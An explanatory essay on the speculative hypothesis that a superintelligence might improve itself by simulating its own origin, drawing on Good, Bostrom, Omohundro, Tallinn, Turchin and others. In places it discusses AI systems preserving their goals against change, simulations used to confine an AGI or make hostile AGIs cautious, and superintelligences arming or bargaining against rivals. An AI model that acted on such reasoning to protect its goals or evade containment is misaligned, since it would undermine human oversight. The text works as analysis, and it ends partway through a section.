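# Could a superintelligence improve itself by simulating its own origin?

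## The hypothesis and the ideas behind it

The origin-simulation hypothesis is that a superintelligent machine might improve itself by simulating the history that produced it, rerunning that history with changes, and learning from versions that turned out better. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. An origin simulation is a system's simulation of the history that led to it, or of variants of that history.

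The idea is speculative, since it concerns machines that nobody has built, and no single published work appears to set it out in full. The idea of a program that rewrites itself comes from computer science, and the idea of a simulated history comes from philosophy. A few writers on the far future have combined the two for their own purposes. The five-step version below is a reconstruction from those parts.

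### The loop

The searcher is the superintelligence that runs the simulations. It starts by building a model of its own past. It then picks branch points, which are moments in the simulated history from which it will run several continuations. Each continuation runs until an AI system emerges, and that system is a candidate. The searcher ranks the candidates by an evaluation standard, which is its measure for comparing candidates or outcomes. It then changes its own design based on the ranking.

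| Step | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Model the origin | Historical records, physical traces, the searcher's knowledge of its own design | A simulated history that ends in the searcher or something very close to it |
| Vary it at branch points | That history and a choice of moments to alter | A set of altered starting states |
| Run each variant | One altered starting state | A candidate, and the world it emerged in |
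| Rank the candidates | The candidates and an evaluation standard | An ordering, ideally with reasons for it |
| Change oneself accordingly | The ordering and the searcher's present design | A modified searcher, or a successor |

Suppose the searcher descends from a system that a laboratory trained first on mathematics and only later on dealing with people. The searcher reconstructs the laboratory, its staff and enough of the surrounding world to reproduce the choice of training order and its consequences. It then resets the simulation to the week of that decision, has the staff choose the opposite order, and runs it forward thirty simulated years. In some runs, a war or a funding cut prevents any advanced system from appearing, so there is no candidate to evaluate. In others, a system emerges that is slower at mathematics than the searcher but much better at predicting what people will do.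 Whether this system is better overall depends on the evaluation standard. If it is, the searcher still has to work out which feature made the difference and whether that feature would help a design with a different history.

The last step produces a searcher, so the process can repeat. The second round will go better than the first only if the change made the searcher better at the tasks in the loop, such as modelling the past or judging candidates.

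### Superintelligence and self-improvement

The self-improvement half of the hypothesis goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His inference is about what such a machine could do, not whether it would choose to build something better than itself.

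Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) observe in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that "superintelligence" has since displaced Good's word. They warn that people associate intelligence with modesty, honesty and care, whereas AI researchers mean something closer to the ability to achieve goals, whatever those are, across a wide variety of environments. In their example, a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips would be extremely good at making them, and nothing about its intelligence would lead it to stop or pursue a different goal. What counts as "better" in the hypothesis therefore depends on the searcher's goal. A paperclip-maximising searcher would rank highest whichever candidate promised the most paperclips, and the welfare of the people in that candidate's history would matter only so far as it affected the number of paperclips.

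Self-improvement is a change that a system makes to itself, or to its successor, that makes it better at reaching its goals. It is recursive when each improvement helps to produce the next. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) illustrates the difference with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. A recursive process would have to avoid these diminishing returns, because the system would also be getting better at improving itself. On Yampolskiy's account, inventing a faster kind of memory would qualify as recursive, but buying more memory would not.

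The definition includes successors because it is hard to say what the "self" in self-improvement refers to if most of the code changes from one generation to the next. Yampolskiy, who raises this problem, suggests setting it aside and describing the system as one that tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

Yampolskiy also distinguishes two ways in which a program might discover improvements. It could go through every possible string of source code up to some length and select one that provably improves on the original. This is sure to find a superior program if one exists within the limit, but it takes far too much computation to be practical. Or the program could design and test its own replacement, as a competent engineer would. Origin simulation borrows from both methods. It searches only systems that some course of events could have produced, and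 it provides a record of how each candidate behaved in a simulated world. However, the searcher has to simulate a stretch of history to reach each candidate. Yampolskiy regards it as an open problem whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself, and adding a simulation to the process does not settle that.

### Ancestor simulation and the missing motive

The other half of the hypothesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published what he called the simulation argument in 2003. An ancestor simulation, in his terminology, is a simulation of a civilisation's own past, detailed enough to contain conscious people. The argument's conclusion is a trilemma, and Bostrom (2005), in *Why Make a Matrix?*, restated it for general readers. At least one of the following is true:

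- Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they reach technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilisation has any interest in running ancestor simulations.
- Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

Let *p* be the share of civilisations at our stage that go on to mature, *i* the share of mature ones that run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number of simulations each of those runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the share of all such people who are simulated is *piN* / (*piN* + 1). Suppose only one civilisation in a hundred matures, and only one mature civilisation in a hundred runs ancestor simulations, but each of those runs a million. Then *piN* is 100, and about 99 per cent of the people are simulated. Bostrom argues that computing power would let *N* be enormous. The simulated share can then be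 low only if *p* or *i* is tiny, and those are the other two options on the list.

The simulators' motive enters this calculation only as a number, *i*. The trilemma holds whatever their reasons are, and Bostrom does not try to establish any. He suggests that future historians might want to learn about their past or explore counterfactual history (in a world that Napoleon had conquered, they might simulate his defeat), artists might make simulations as people now make films, and tourists might want to visit a bygone age. He also suggests that *i* might be close to zero, because mature civilisations might forbid the practice on ethical grounds, have easier ways to enjoy themselves, or have science so advanced that simulating their own history would teach them little. He writes that "we know almost nothing" about the actual motives.

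The motive affects *N* as well as *i*. A historian with one question might need only a handful of runs. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) lists possible purposes and gives rough numbers of simulations for several of them. Its figures are between ten and some thousands for keeping a first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with human-level competence in all areas) confined in a virtual world, and perhaps trillions for making every potentially hostile AGI doubt whether it is in the real world. These are guesses with no calculation behind them, but they illustrate how much the number of simulations depends on their purpose.

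The origin-simulation hypothesis proposes self-improvement as the motive that fills this gap. Two works come close to it. The first is *Why Now?* (Tallinn, 2012), a Singularity Summit talk by Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and investor who helped found Skype. He asked why a person might find himself alive just before the singularity, the point at which self-improving AI begins to advance rapidly. Tallinn imagined superintelligences that simulate the emergence of many possible superintelligences, reusing the parts of history that those have in common. He wanted to explain how such machines might find someone to talk to, and did not discuss improving the simulator. He also told his audience that everything he had said "was just a hypothesis".

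Turchin and colleagues come closer to the hypothesis. Their list includes the "singularity simulation", which reruns the arrival of self-improving AGI under different initial conditions, and they think a future AGI "will probably have an instrumental need to explore its origins". One use they mention is testing, since a self-improving AI has to check new versions of itself for safety and stability, and simulating a singularity may be a good way to do that. This is close to the loop but weaker, because the AI already has the new design and uses the simulation to test it. In the full hypothesis, the new design also comes from the simulated histories, a step added by the reconstruction.

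### What the searcher would simulate

People who discuss this subject often conflate three things that a superintelligence might simulate: the actual past, pasts that could have happened, and the origins of other superintelligences. Turchin and colleagues draw part of this distinction by separating simulations of a past civilisation from simulations of a merely possible one.

A reconstruction of the actual past can be right or wrong, and evidence can help show which. If the searcher's model predicts a letter that turns up in an archive, that counts in the model's favour. An accurate reconstruction could show the searcher where its design and goals came from, including any habit that came from an accident of its training, but it wouldn't by itself give the searcher anything to compare itself with.

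The loop depends on comparing the actual past with alternative pasts. The searcher cannot check its simulations of these alternatives, because no records exist of what would have happened if, for example, the laboratory had trained its system in the opposite order. Its confidence in a variant can rest only on the model's success with the actual past and on the assumption that the model stays reliable after the change.

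Tallinn's subject is the origins of other superintelligences. These may be unrelated to the searcher's own history, in which case simulating them is not origin simulation in the strict sense. The searcher would want to learn about minds it may have to deal with. For example, Turchin and colleagues suggest that an AGI might want to know what other AGIs exist in the universe so that it could trade with those it can never contact. That proposal relies on acausal reasoning, which means choosing an act partly for what it implies about agents the act cannot physically affect. They also describe using simulations to create self-locating uncertainty (which they call "indexical uncertainty"). This means not knowing which of several indistinguishable situations one is in, such as being the original or a simulated copy. A hostile AGI that knew of many simulated copies of itself might behave more cautiously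 in case it was one of them.

The distinction between alternative pasts and other superintelligences blurs as the branch point moves back in time. If one training decision is changed, the candidate may still be recognisably related to the searcher, but if the outcome of a war two centuries earlier is changed, whatever emerges is for practical purposes unrelated to it. The two cases still differ in whether the searcher uses the result as a design to learn from or as a party to bargain with.

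### Could, would, and would it help?

The hypothesis also combines three claims that need different evidence: that a superintelligence could simulate its origin, that it would have reason to, and that doing so would improve it.

Whether a superintelligence could simulate its own origin is a question for physics and computer science. The answer depends on how much computation it takes to simulate a history, how much of the past can be recovered from surviving evidence, and whether a system can contain a working model of something as complex as itself. Even a superintelligence that could run such a simulation might not do so. One of the three options in Bostrom's trilemma is that civilisations able to run ancestor simulations choose not to.

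Of the three questions, whether it would help is the least explored. The blog essay *The Eon of Simulation* objects that most talk of recursive self-improvement skips the question "improve toward what?" A system may be able to rewrite its own code without knowing what it should become. The essay conjectures that self-improvement matters only to the extent that a simulation runs efficiently and its solutions transfer to the outside world. Origin simulations seem likely to face a tradeoff between the two. A searcher that simulates every relevant detail of a century can complete few runs with its available computing power, while one that simplifies may end up with a candidate that thrives only because of the simplifications. Ranking candidates is also difficult. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* counts the measurement of intelligence among the intrinsic obstacles to self-improvement, because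 intelligence does not lie along a single line. A candidate that is better at some things and worse at others has no obvious place in a ranking.

A searcher might also have a reason to run simulations that don't improve its design, such as simulating other superintelligences in order to bargain with them. Or origin simulation might work, but the searcher might not use it because studying its own code would produce the same improvement with fewer resources. Anyone defending the hypothesis has to show that the method would be both useful and better than the alternatives.

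A further doubt concerns motive, and it applies to self-improvement of any kind. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts that self-improvement may be technically possible and even easy, but argues that most AIs capable of it would have very good reasons to refuse, since an improved AI would threaten its unimproved original in the same way that smarter-than-human AI threatens humans. If he is right, most searchers could still model their past, run the variants and rank the candidates, but would not take the loop's final step of changing their own design. The objection looks strongest where the improved version is a separate successor with its own goals, and weaker where the searcher alters one component and can verify that its goals have stayed the same.

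## Why a superintelligence might simulate its origin

Salib's doubt about motive is a reply to the argument that a capable system will try to improve itself because improvement helps with almost any goal. Much of the writing on superintelligence takes this argument for granted. An early version appears in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argues that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained that a more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning improves everything a system does from then on, so even a small gain adds up over its whole future.

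By the same reasoning, self-modification is risky for the system. A change that subtly altered its goals would also last, and the system would from then on behave badly by its present standards. Omohundro therefore expected nearly every such system to have "a strong drive to model itself very carefully" before it changed anything. He doesn't discuss simulating the past, and a system could model itself by reading its own code. But some questions about a design, such as why it has a certain feature, are hard to answer from the code alone.

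Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Better cognition is one such goal, and many kinds of information are valuable for the same reason. But he noted that an agent with access to reliable advice may have little use for more intelligence, and that an agent may prefer to know less if the drawbacks of knowledge outweigh its benefits. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The incentive to improve cognition is strongest for an agent that has nearly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

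One criticism of this thesis is that an agent with randomly chosen desires would have at most an even chance of choosing to enhance its cognition. Defenders reply that the models behind this result leave out the kind of action in dispute, where an agent gets into a better position now to pursue its goals later.

If the thesis holds, a superintelligence will usually want to think and predict better. That doesn't mean it will want to simulate its own origin, which is one method among many and takes a lot of computation. The case for this method depends on what the superintelligence could learn from it.

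### Checking its predictions against the past

Some proponents of the simulation argument hold that advanced AIs would have to simulate their past to test and refine their predictions about the future. This would resemble hindcasting in climate science. For example, an AI might start its model of society from the state of the world in 1990, run it forward to 2020, and look for faults in the model wherever the result differs from historical records.

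The searcher's own origin could be a good test case, because a laboratory that builds an advanced AI leaves behind code, training logs and correspondence, and the searcher can inspect the end product, itself, in full. But the searcher already knows the outcome, so it could adjust the model until it fits without improving its forecasts. To guard against this, it would have to hold back some of the records when fitting the model. History also happened only once. If the model gives a 30 per cent chance to something that did happen, that single event is little evidence of whether 30 per cent was right. The searcher would need to score the model on thousands of smaller events, such as prices or the dates of letters.

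Tallinn made the stronger claim, in passing, that in a universe a computer could in principle reproduce, even a superintelligence might have to run simulations to predict and plan. The forum essay *Dreams of AIXI* goes further and argues that simulation is the core of intelligence. It bases this on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The essay also argues that as real agents approach that ideal, their simulations will approach the fidelity of real universes, including conscious inhabitants.

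Critics point out that programmers often work out what a program does by reasoning about its code, without running it, and a superintelligence should be far better at that. Defenders answer that engineers who design a chip with billions of transistors still have to simulate it in detail before they build it. A human society seems at least as hard to analyse as a chip, since nobody designed it to be easy to analyse. This makes some simulation likely, though it could be much coarser than the one described in the essay.

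Better prediction counts as self-improvement if the searcher then corrects its models. But better prediction is a reason to simulate history in general, and the searcher's own origin matters for this purpose only because the evidence about it may be unusually good.

### Accidents and missed designs

Two further motives concern the superintelligence's own design. Neither seems to be stated outright in any published argument, and Omohundro's remarks on self-modelling are the closest source.

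The first reason is to find out which of its features were accidents. Omohundro observes that the builders of early systems may leave goals implicit in an algorithm, and that a system would want to make those goals explicit before later versions began making changes. Salib adds that subgoals, the intermediate aims a system develops in pursuit of its final goal, emerge spontaneously during learning, so its makers cannot set them directly.

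Suppose a superintelligence finds that it is strongly reluctant to gamble. Inspecting its code might reveal this trait, but would be a poor guide to how easily the trait could have been absent. To find out, it could rerun its training a thousand times with small variations, such as a different order of examples. If the reluctance appears in 990 runs, something stable produced it, perhaps the architecture or the tasks, but if it appears in only 40, the superintelligence has it by luck.

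Learning that a feature arose by accident removes one reason to think it serves a purpose, but the feature may still be good. The discovery matters even less for final goals. Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. A paperclip maximiser that traced its goal to a typing error would have no reason, by its own standards, to abandon that goal. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent with a final goal about what kind of agent to be. A system whose goal was to do what its makers intended would be another exception, since the typing error would be a mistake by its own standards.

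Salib's argument suggests a different use for the same reruns. He expects a rational AI of roughly human ability to put off improving itself until it can ensure that an improved version would share its goals. Rerunning its own training would give it evidence about how goals shift when the training procedure changes. Salib doesn't propose this, but if he is right, an AI might simulate its origin as safety research well before it was willing to change itself.

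The other motive is to find designs that the searcher's makers missed. Developers have limited time and money, and they may stop at the first design that succeeds. Competition only partly corrects this. Omohundro notes that markets and evolution create pressure to fix the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas an AI examining its own structure could consider every weakness it might have. A simulated history in which a rival approach got the funding, or the laboratory had two more years, might produce a candidate with strengths the searcher lacks.

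Finding ideas for self-improvement is the motive that best fits the origin-simulation hypothesis, but a superintelligence might also find them through ordinary engineering. It is by definition a far better designer than its makers were, so it's not obvious why it should look for ideas among the machines they could have built. A simulated history might produce combinations of design and upbringing that no designer would think to try, but nobody has given a reason to expect this to happen often enough to justify the simulation.

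### Studying intelligence in general

A superintelligence might also run such simulations mainly to learn how minds work, rather than to improve its own design. *The Future of Benchmarking and the Meaning of Life*, a blog essay, assumes that every civilisation eventually studies intelligence and that any civilisation that does so will run many simulations, mainly to understand intelligence better. It also assumes that further civilisations will emerge inside these simulations, and that their minds will become conscious, at least from their own point of view. The simulated civilisations then run simulations of their own. If each universe runs 1,000 simulations and there are ten levels, about 10<sup>27</sup> universes exist and only one of them is unsimulated. The essay concludes that our world probably exists as a test of intelligence for someone else.

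According to the essay, a simulated world offers a way to test minds when nobody knows the answers in advance. An AI that is supposed to make new discoveries can't be graded against an answer key, just as no one could have written Einstein's results into a test before he had them. A tester could instead put the AI in a simulated world and see what it achieves. The essay's example is an AI placed on an island with no prior human knowledge, to see whether it discovers general relativity. A superintelligence that wanted to compare minds, possibly including minds better than its own, would have the same problem of lacking an answer key.

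The essay is weak evidence about simulators' motives, though. The author assumes that simulators are mainly interested in intelligence, and supports this by pointing out that researchers today train and test AI systems in simulated environments. Those environments are built around tasks, and none replays a history. The author also concedes that the thought experiment is hard to falsify and that its probabilities depend on counting every conscious being equally. Finally, the author expects simulators to build worlds unlike their own, containing only the phenomena they care about. A simulator studying intelligence in general would have little reason to favour the history that led to itself.

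### Finding out what other superintelligences want

The motive raised most often in these discussions is contact with other superintelligences, which is unrelated to the searcher's design. Tallinn pointed out that light is very slow from the viewpoint of a fast-thinking machine, that no signal can reach the most distant regions, and that travelling in search of company wastes energy. If two superintelligences each ran an accurate simulation of the other, the exchange might be indistinguishable from a real conversation.

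The forum post *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* describes a more defensive motive, in which the simulator wants to know who its enemies are or which distant agents it could trade with. Since it can't visit them, it simulates how they might have come into being. Chance plays a large part in that process, so it uses a Monte Carlo method, running the process many times with slightly different conditions and counting how often each result appears. To save computing power, it reruns most often the thoughts of the people who had the greatest influence on the final AI. One commenter estimated that an AI would need at least several million simulations to learn how common different kinds of AI are and what goals they tend to have.

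In a related proposal, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet rivals for resources as it expands through space, so it simulates many histories that lead from biological life to superintelligence. It saves computation by faking distant stars and most of human history. If it finds that seven in ten of the resulting AIs keep their agreements, it might prepare to bargain, whereas at one in ten it might put the same resources into weapons.

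*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* considers the possibility that powerful entities already dominate the cosmos at the largest scale, including superintelligences able to run vast numbers of human-like histories. A new superintelligence that took this possibility seriously would also want some idea of what those entities prefer.

A superintelligence might simulate its own origin because that is the only case of a superintelligence emerging for which it has detailed evidence. It can check its model against that case, then vary the conditions until it reaches histories quite unlike its own. No one knows how far a model checked against one case can be trusted on alien ones. Sceptics suggest that an AI preparing to meet an unknown rival would do better to build defences and study game theory. The usual reply is that simulation takes far fewer resources than interstellar travel, and that mistakes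 in a first encounter could do great harm. Even if that's right, the returns would diminish as the estimates stabilised, so the project might take up only a small share of a large civilisation's resources.

### What the information is worth

Wanting some information does not by itself justify the resources needed to get it. Bostrom describes the standard measure of what information is worth, which decision theorists call the value of information. It is the expected value of the best decision an agent can make with the information, minus the expected value of the best decision it can make without it. Information that will never change the agent's decisions therefore has no value by this measure, so each of the five motives needs to be matched with decisions that the information could change.

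| What the searcher wants to learn | Decision it could change | Is this self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| How well its models predict the known past | Which models to trust and which to correct | Yes, in prediction |
| Which of its features were accidents | Which features to re-examine | Only if it then changes one |
| Which designs its makers missed | Whether to adopt another design | Yes |
| How minds work in general | Which lines of research to follow | Indirectly |
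| What other superintelligences want | Whether to bargain, avoid or arm | No |

Suppose a searcher's present design is worth 100 units by the searcher's own standard, and a design it missed is worth 130 with probability 0.1 and 60 otherwise. Adopting the missed design without testing it has an expected value of 0.1 × 130 + 0.9 × 60 = 67, so the searcher keeps its present design. Now suppose it can first run a simulation that reveals the missed design's value without error. It switches if that value is 130 and otherwise stays at 100, so its expected value is 0.1 × 130 + 0.9 × 100 = 103. The simulation is worth 3 units, and the searcher should run it only if the resources the simulation uses are worth less than that.

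An imperfect simulation can be worth much less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose it correctly classifies 90 per cent of good designs and 90 per cent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 alternatives of this kind, 100 are good and 900 are bad, so 90 good designs and 90 bad ones pass. A design that passes is therefore good only half the time, and adopting one has an expected value of 95. The searcher would do better to stay at 100 whatever the result, so the simulation is worth nothing here. It starts to have value at an accuracy of just over 92 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is worth about 1 unit.

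Each additional simulation adds value, but less than the one before. If a superintelligence perfectly simulates ten independent alternatives of the same kind, it has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one good design, and the whole set is worth about 19.5 units. The first simulation adds 3 units and the tenth only about 1.2.

Whether 3 units is a lot depends on what the 100 units represent. If they stand for everything the searcher will ever achieve, a 3 per cent gain could justify an amount of computing that looks absurd by human standards. A searcher with modest goals and plenty of resources might run simulations for a much smaller gain. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. It keeps checking its count for ever, because each check slightly raises its confidence and it has no better use for the resources. An agent that wants as many paperclips as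 possible has more reason to limit its computing, since every computer it builds uses up material for paperclips.

Besides the resources a simulation needs, the searcher should consider whether it would learn anything from the simulation that it couldn't learn more easily. If a week of ordinary testing would settle whether the alternative is worth 130 or 60, the testing provides the gain of 3 units, and simulating the design's history adds nothing. This problem applies to missed designs because the searcher can build and test a design without knowing any history in which people invented it. It applies less to the question of accidents when that question concerns decisions by the searcher's makers, because no test on the finished system can repeat those decisions.

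Bostrom warns that the measure is idealised. It assumes that the agent does not value knowledge as an end in itself and that other agents can't observe its internal workings. A superintelligence that cared about its history for its own sake might run origin simulations even if this calculation counted them as a net loss.

### Would a mature science need replays?

One commenter on *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* doubted that superintelligences would simulate people at all. The commenter argued that they "would solve science" and almost certainly not use biological processes, so nature would have nothing of value to offer them. Another commenter saw no reason to waste that much effort simulating "entire inefficient minds" to investigate anything.

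The usual reply is that knowing the laws of nature is different from knowing what they lead to. A complete theory of physics would not include which laboratory built the first superintelligence in a given history or what goals it gave the machine. Those could depend on small events. For example, someone's death might change the mood of a worker who labels training data, which might slightly change the labels and affect how the AI turns out. A searcher may have to simulate the process to learn how often such accidents change the outcome.

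The objection can be revised to avoid this problem. Engineers simulate cars and aircraft without tracking molecules, because regularities at larger scales let them ignore nearly all the smaller detail. A mature science of societies and of machine learning might similarly let a superintelligence predict roughly what kind of AI a civilisation would build from a simplified model, perhaps one with no conscious people in it. The superintelligence would still be modelling its origin, but in much less detail than in an ancestor simulation in Bostrom's sense.

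This weakens some motives for simulation more than others. It seriously weakens the case for looking for missed designs, since a finished theory of intelligence would presumably yield good designs directly. It weakens the case for studying minds in general about as much, since such a theory would already have completed that study. It has less effect on the case for searching for other superintelligences, because their goals depend partly on historical accidents that no general theory contains. But that search needs a broad sample of possible civilisations, and it isn't clear why human history should get more than a small share of the simulations.

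Timing makes the case for such simulations harder to defend. A superintelligence would learn the most from replaying its origin while its science was still immature, which is also when it would have the least computing power and the least reliable models for running the replays.

### Simulation adds no observations

The other objection is that a simulation can only draw out what its model already implies. The best source for this objection is *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), which makes an argument about self-improvement in general. It starts from Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence *I*, d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *O* is optimisation power, the effort going into improvement, and *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to being improved. If *O* rises in proportion to intelligence and *R* stays constant, growth is exponential. If *R* also rises in proportion to intelligence,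 perhaps because the system finds the easy improvements first, intelligence grows at a steady rate and there is no explosion.

To see how *R* might behave, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He models a predicting agent with Bayes' rule, *P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*)*P*(*H*)/*P*(*D*), which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after the agent has seen data *D*. He finds four things that such an agent could try to improve:

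- **Accuracy**, or how closely its calculations follow the rule. No agent can do better than following it perfectly.
- **Speed**, which the hardware limits.
- **The prior**, *P*(*H*), its starting assumptions before any data. By definition these come from no evidence, so the agent has no intelligent way to revise them.
- **Data**, which has no fixed limit, but which the agent can get only by interacting with the world.

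Self-modification alone can improve the first two, up to their limits. Benthall concludes that an agent trying to predict better would most need faster hardware and better data.

He does not discuss origin simulation, but his model applies to it directly. A simulation is a calculation from hypotheses and data that the searcher already has. An ideal Bayesian agent has already worked out every consequence of its beliefs, so the result *S* of simulating its past would not change the probability it assigns to a hypothesis *H* given its data *D*: *P*(*H*|*D*, *S*) = *P*(*H*|*D*).

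No real system, however, draws every conclusion that its evidence supports. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet a player who knows the rules still learns a great deal by playing against itself. In Benthall's terms, simulation improves accuracy, because it brings the searcher's conclusions closer to the ones its evidence supports. This kind of gain has a limit, but the argument doesn't show how far below it a superintelligence would be. Benthall says that his reasoning is not decisive against an intelligence explosion.

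The prior may also be less fixed in practice than in his model. Many of a trained system's built-in assumptions come from its training data, so they are conclusions from earlier evidence. A searcher that traced a confident assumption to a quirk in that data would have good reason to trust it less. Simulation can also show which observations are worth making. If two accounts of the laboratory's past imply different contents for a surviving hard disk, the searcher can read that disk to help decide between them.

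Errors in the model are a harder problem. If the searcher misunderstands how training produces goals, every rerun will contain the same misunderstanding, and a million consistent results will still be wrong. In the worked example, repetition might never raise the accuracy above the 92 per cent at which a verdict becomes worth having. *The Eon of Simulation*, which treats benchmarks as narrow simulations, similarly argues that a system that gets better at one has really improved, but only as far as the simulation allows.

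Benthall's emphasis on data also suggests a way to study some of these questions with fewer resources. A searcher unsure how training shapes goals could train a thousand small systems in the real world instead of simulating a thousand laboratories, and the real systems might behave in ways that its model had ruled out. It could not run such experiments on the choices of people long dead, or on civilisations that it cannot reach.

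## Searching through alternative histories

To learn from its makers' choices, a searcher has to simulate the choices they didn't make, and the number of alternatives grows quickly with the number of decisions. Ten decisions with three options each allow 59,049 histories. The searcher can reduce the work by sharing computation between histories that begin the same way, or by running only some of them.

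### Tallinn's tree search

The nearest thing to an algorithm for this comes from the end of Tallinn's talk, where he borrowed a standard programming technique called tree search. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Simulate one history all the way to its superintelligence.
2. Back up one step, to the last branch point, and run a different continuation from there. Repeat until that point has no untried continuations.
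3. Back up two steps, to the branch point before that, and run a different continuation from there, along with every variation that can follow it.
4. Keep backing up until nothing remains to vary at the earliest branch point.

Tallinn compared this to re-rendering a computer-generated film. The programmer erases the last frame and draws it differently, then erases the last two frames, and so on. The search computes a shared past only once. If two superintelligences differ only because of events in the final year, the searcher simulates the centuries before that year once and uses them for both.

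Suppose a searcher divides its history into eleven equal segments and runs three continuations at each of the ten branch points between them. The first segment leads to three segments, those lead to nine, and so on, up to 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 final segments, each of which completes one history. The total is 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 59,049 = 88,573 segments, so two thirds of the computation is in the last step. (Tallinn used this concentration near the end to explain why people might find themselves alive just before a singularity.) Running every history separately from the beginning would take 59,049 × 11 = 649,539 segments, about 7.3 times as many.

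The saving is larger when the histories share a long past. If the opening segment is a hundred times as long as the others, separate runs take about 73 times as much computation as the tree. But sharing doesn't stop the number of histories from growing exponentially. An eleventh branch point would raise the total from 88,573 segments to 265,720, and each further branch point would roughly triple it.

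With Tallinn's search order, the searcher needs to store only the ten branch points on the history it is currently varying. But the search changes the latest decisions first, which is a serious drawback if the searcher runs out of computing power partway. After 1,000 complete histories, it would not yet have changed any of the first three decisions, so it would have learned only about the last seven.

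### Looking for a better self

Tallinn's superintelligence searches the tree for other minds worth communicating with. These minds needn't resemble it, and it never compares them with itself. Using the same tree for self-improvement changes several things.

The search now has to start from the searcher's own history, because the first run is the baseline for judging all the others. The searcher also needs a standard for evaluating candidates, and errors in ranking them could undo the benefit of a good search. But because it only wants a better design, it can abandon a simulated history early, for example as soon as a war destroys the laboratories. A superintelligence that wants to know what kinds of minds exist has to follow even the unpleasant histories to the end, because it needs to know about hostile rivals.

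The tree also helps show why one candidate is better than another. Two histories that split at the same branch point have an identical past, so any difference between their candidates must come from the split or from later events. In the earlier example of a laboratory that reverses its training order, the simulated run with the new order might produce a better candidate because a talented engineer fell ill only in the other run.

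The searcher can deal with this by running each option many times with different chance events. Suppose it runs each training order 100 times, and 60 runs with the new order produce a candidate that is good at predicting people, compared with 45 with the old. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so it is probably real. With only ten runs of each, the standard error would be about 22 points, and the same gap would be very weak evidence of a real difference. Three continuations per branch point, as in the arithmetic above, is therefore a low number for learning causes.

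Rerunning history from a late branch point takes little computation, and the searcher can easily borrow features from the resulting candidates to improve itself. But those candidates may be only minor variations on a design it already understands. An early branch point may produce less familiar designs, but their strengths might depend on an architecture the searcher doesn't have.

### Running only some of the histories

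A searcher could choose one continuation at random at each branch point instead of completing the tree, follow the history to its end, and start again. In the example with ten branch points, the options compare as follows. The last figure is an average because the actual number depends on how often the random histories overlap.

| Method | Histories completed | Segments simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Every history, each run from the beginning | 59,049 | 649,539 |
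| Every history, shared pasts run once | 59,049 | 88,573 |
| 1,000 random histories, each run from the beginning | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 random histories, shared pasts run once | 1,000 | about 4,600 |

The accuracy of a random sample depends on how many histories it contains and hardly at all on how many are possible. If 10 per cent of all histories end in an AI that keeps its agreements, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate between 8 and 12 per cent, even if there are a billion possible histories. Random sampling is therefore a good way to learn what other superintelligences tend to be like.

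Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare, excellent design. If six of the 59,049 histories lead to a candidate much better than the searcher, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them.

The forum post *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* suggested rerunning moments more often the more they affect the outcome. Statisticians have a similar method called importance sampling. Suppose a funding committee had a 1 per cent chance of backing a rival laboratory. In 1,000 ordinary runs it would do so about ten times, too few to learn much from. The searcher can instead force that choice in half the runs, which gives it 500 examples. To keep its overall estimates correct, it counts each forced run as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a run and each of the others as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A searcher looking only for a better design can skip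 the weighting, because it doesn't matter how likely history was to produce that design.

According to the post, the simulator would also probably be most interested in the people who got involved with AI first, since they might change the path that everyone else followed, and less interested in those who work on making AI more capable, since they have less effect on what the final AI is like. The second prediction looks wrong for self-improvement, because the searcher would most want to see what would have happened if the engineers had chosen a different architecture or different training methods.

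In another approach, called splitting, the searcher stops a batch of histories partway, discards those that look poor, and makes several copies of those that look good. Each copy then continues with different chance events. This puts more computation into promising histories, but the searcher has to judge a history before it has produced an AI. That judgment could be wrong, since a laboratory may be behind its rivals in a given year because it is trying something harder.

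### Choosing the branch points

Tallinn's comparison with film frames suggests backing up at regular intervals, but most moments in a history probably make no noticeable difference to the AI at the end, so this would waste a lot of computation. Neither his talk nor the forum post gives a rule for choosing better moments.

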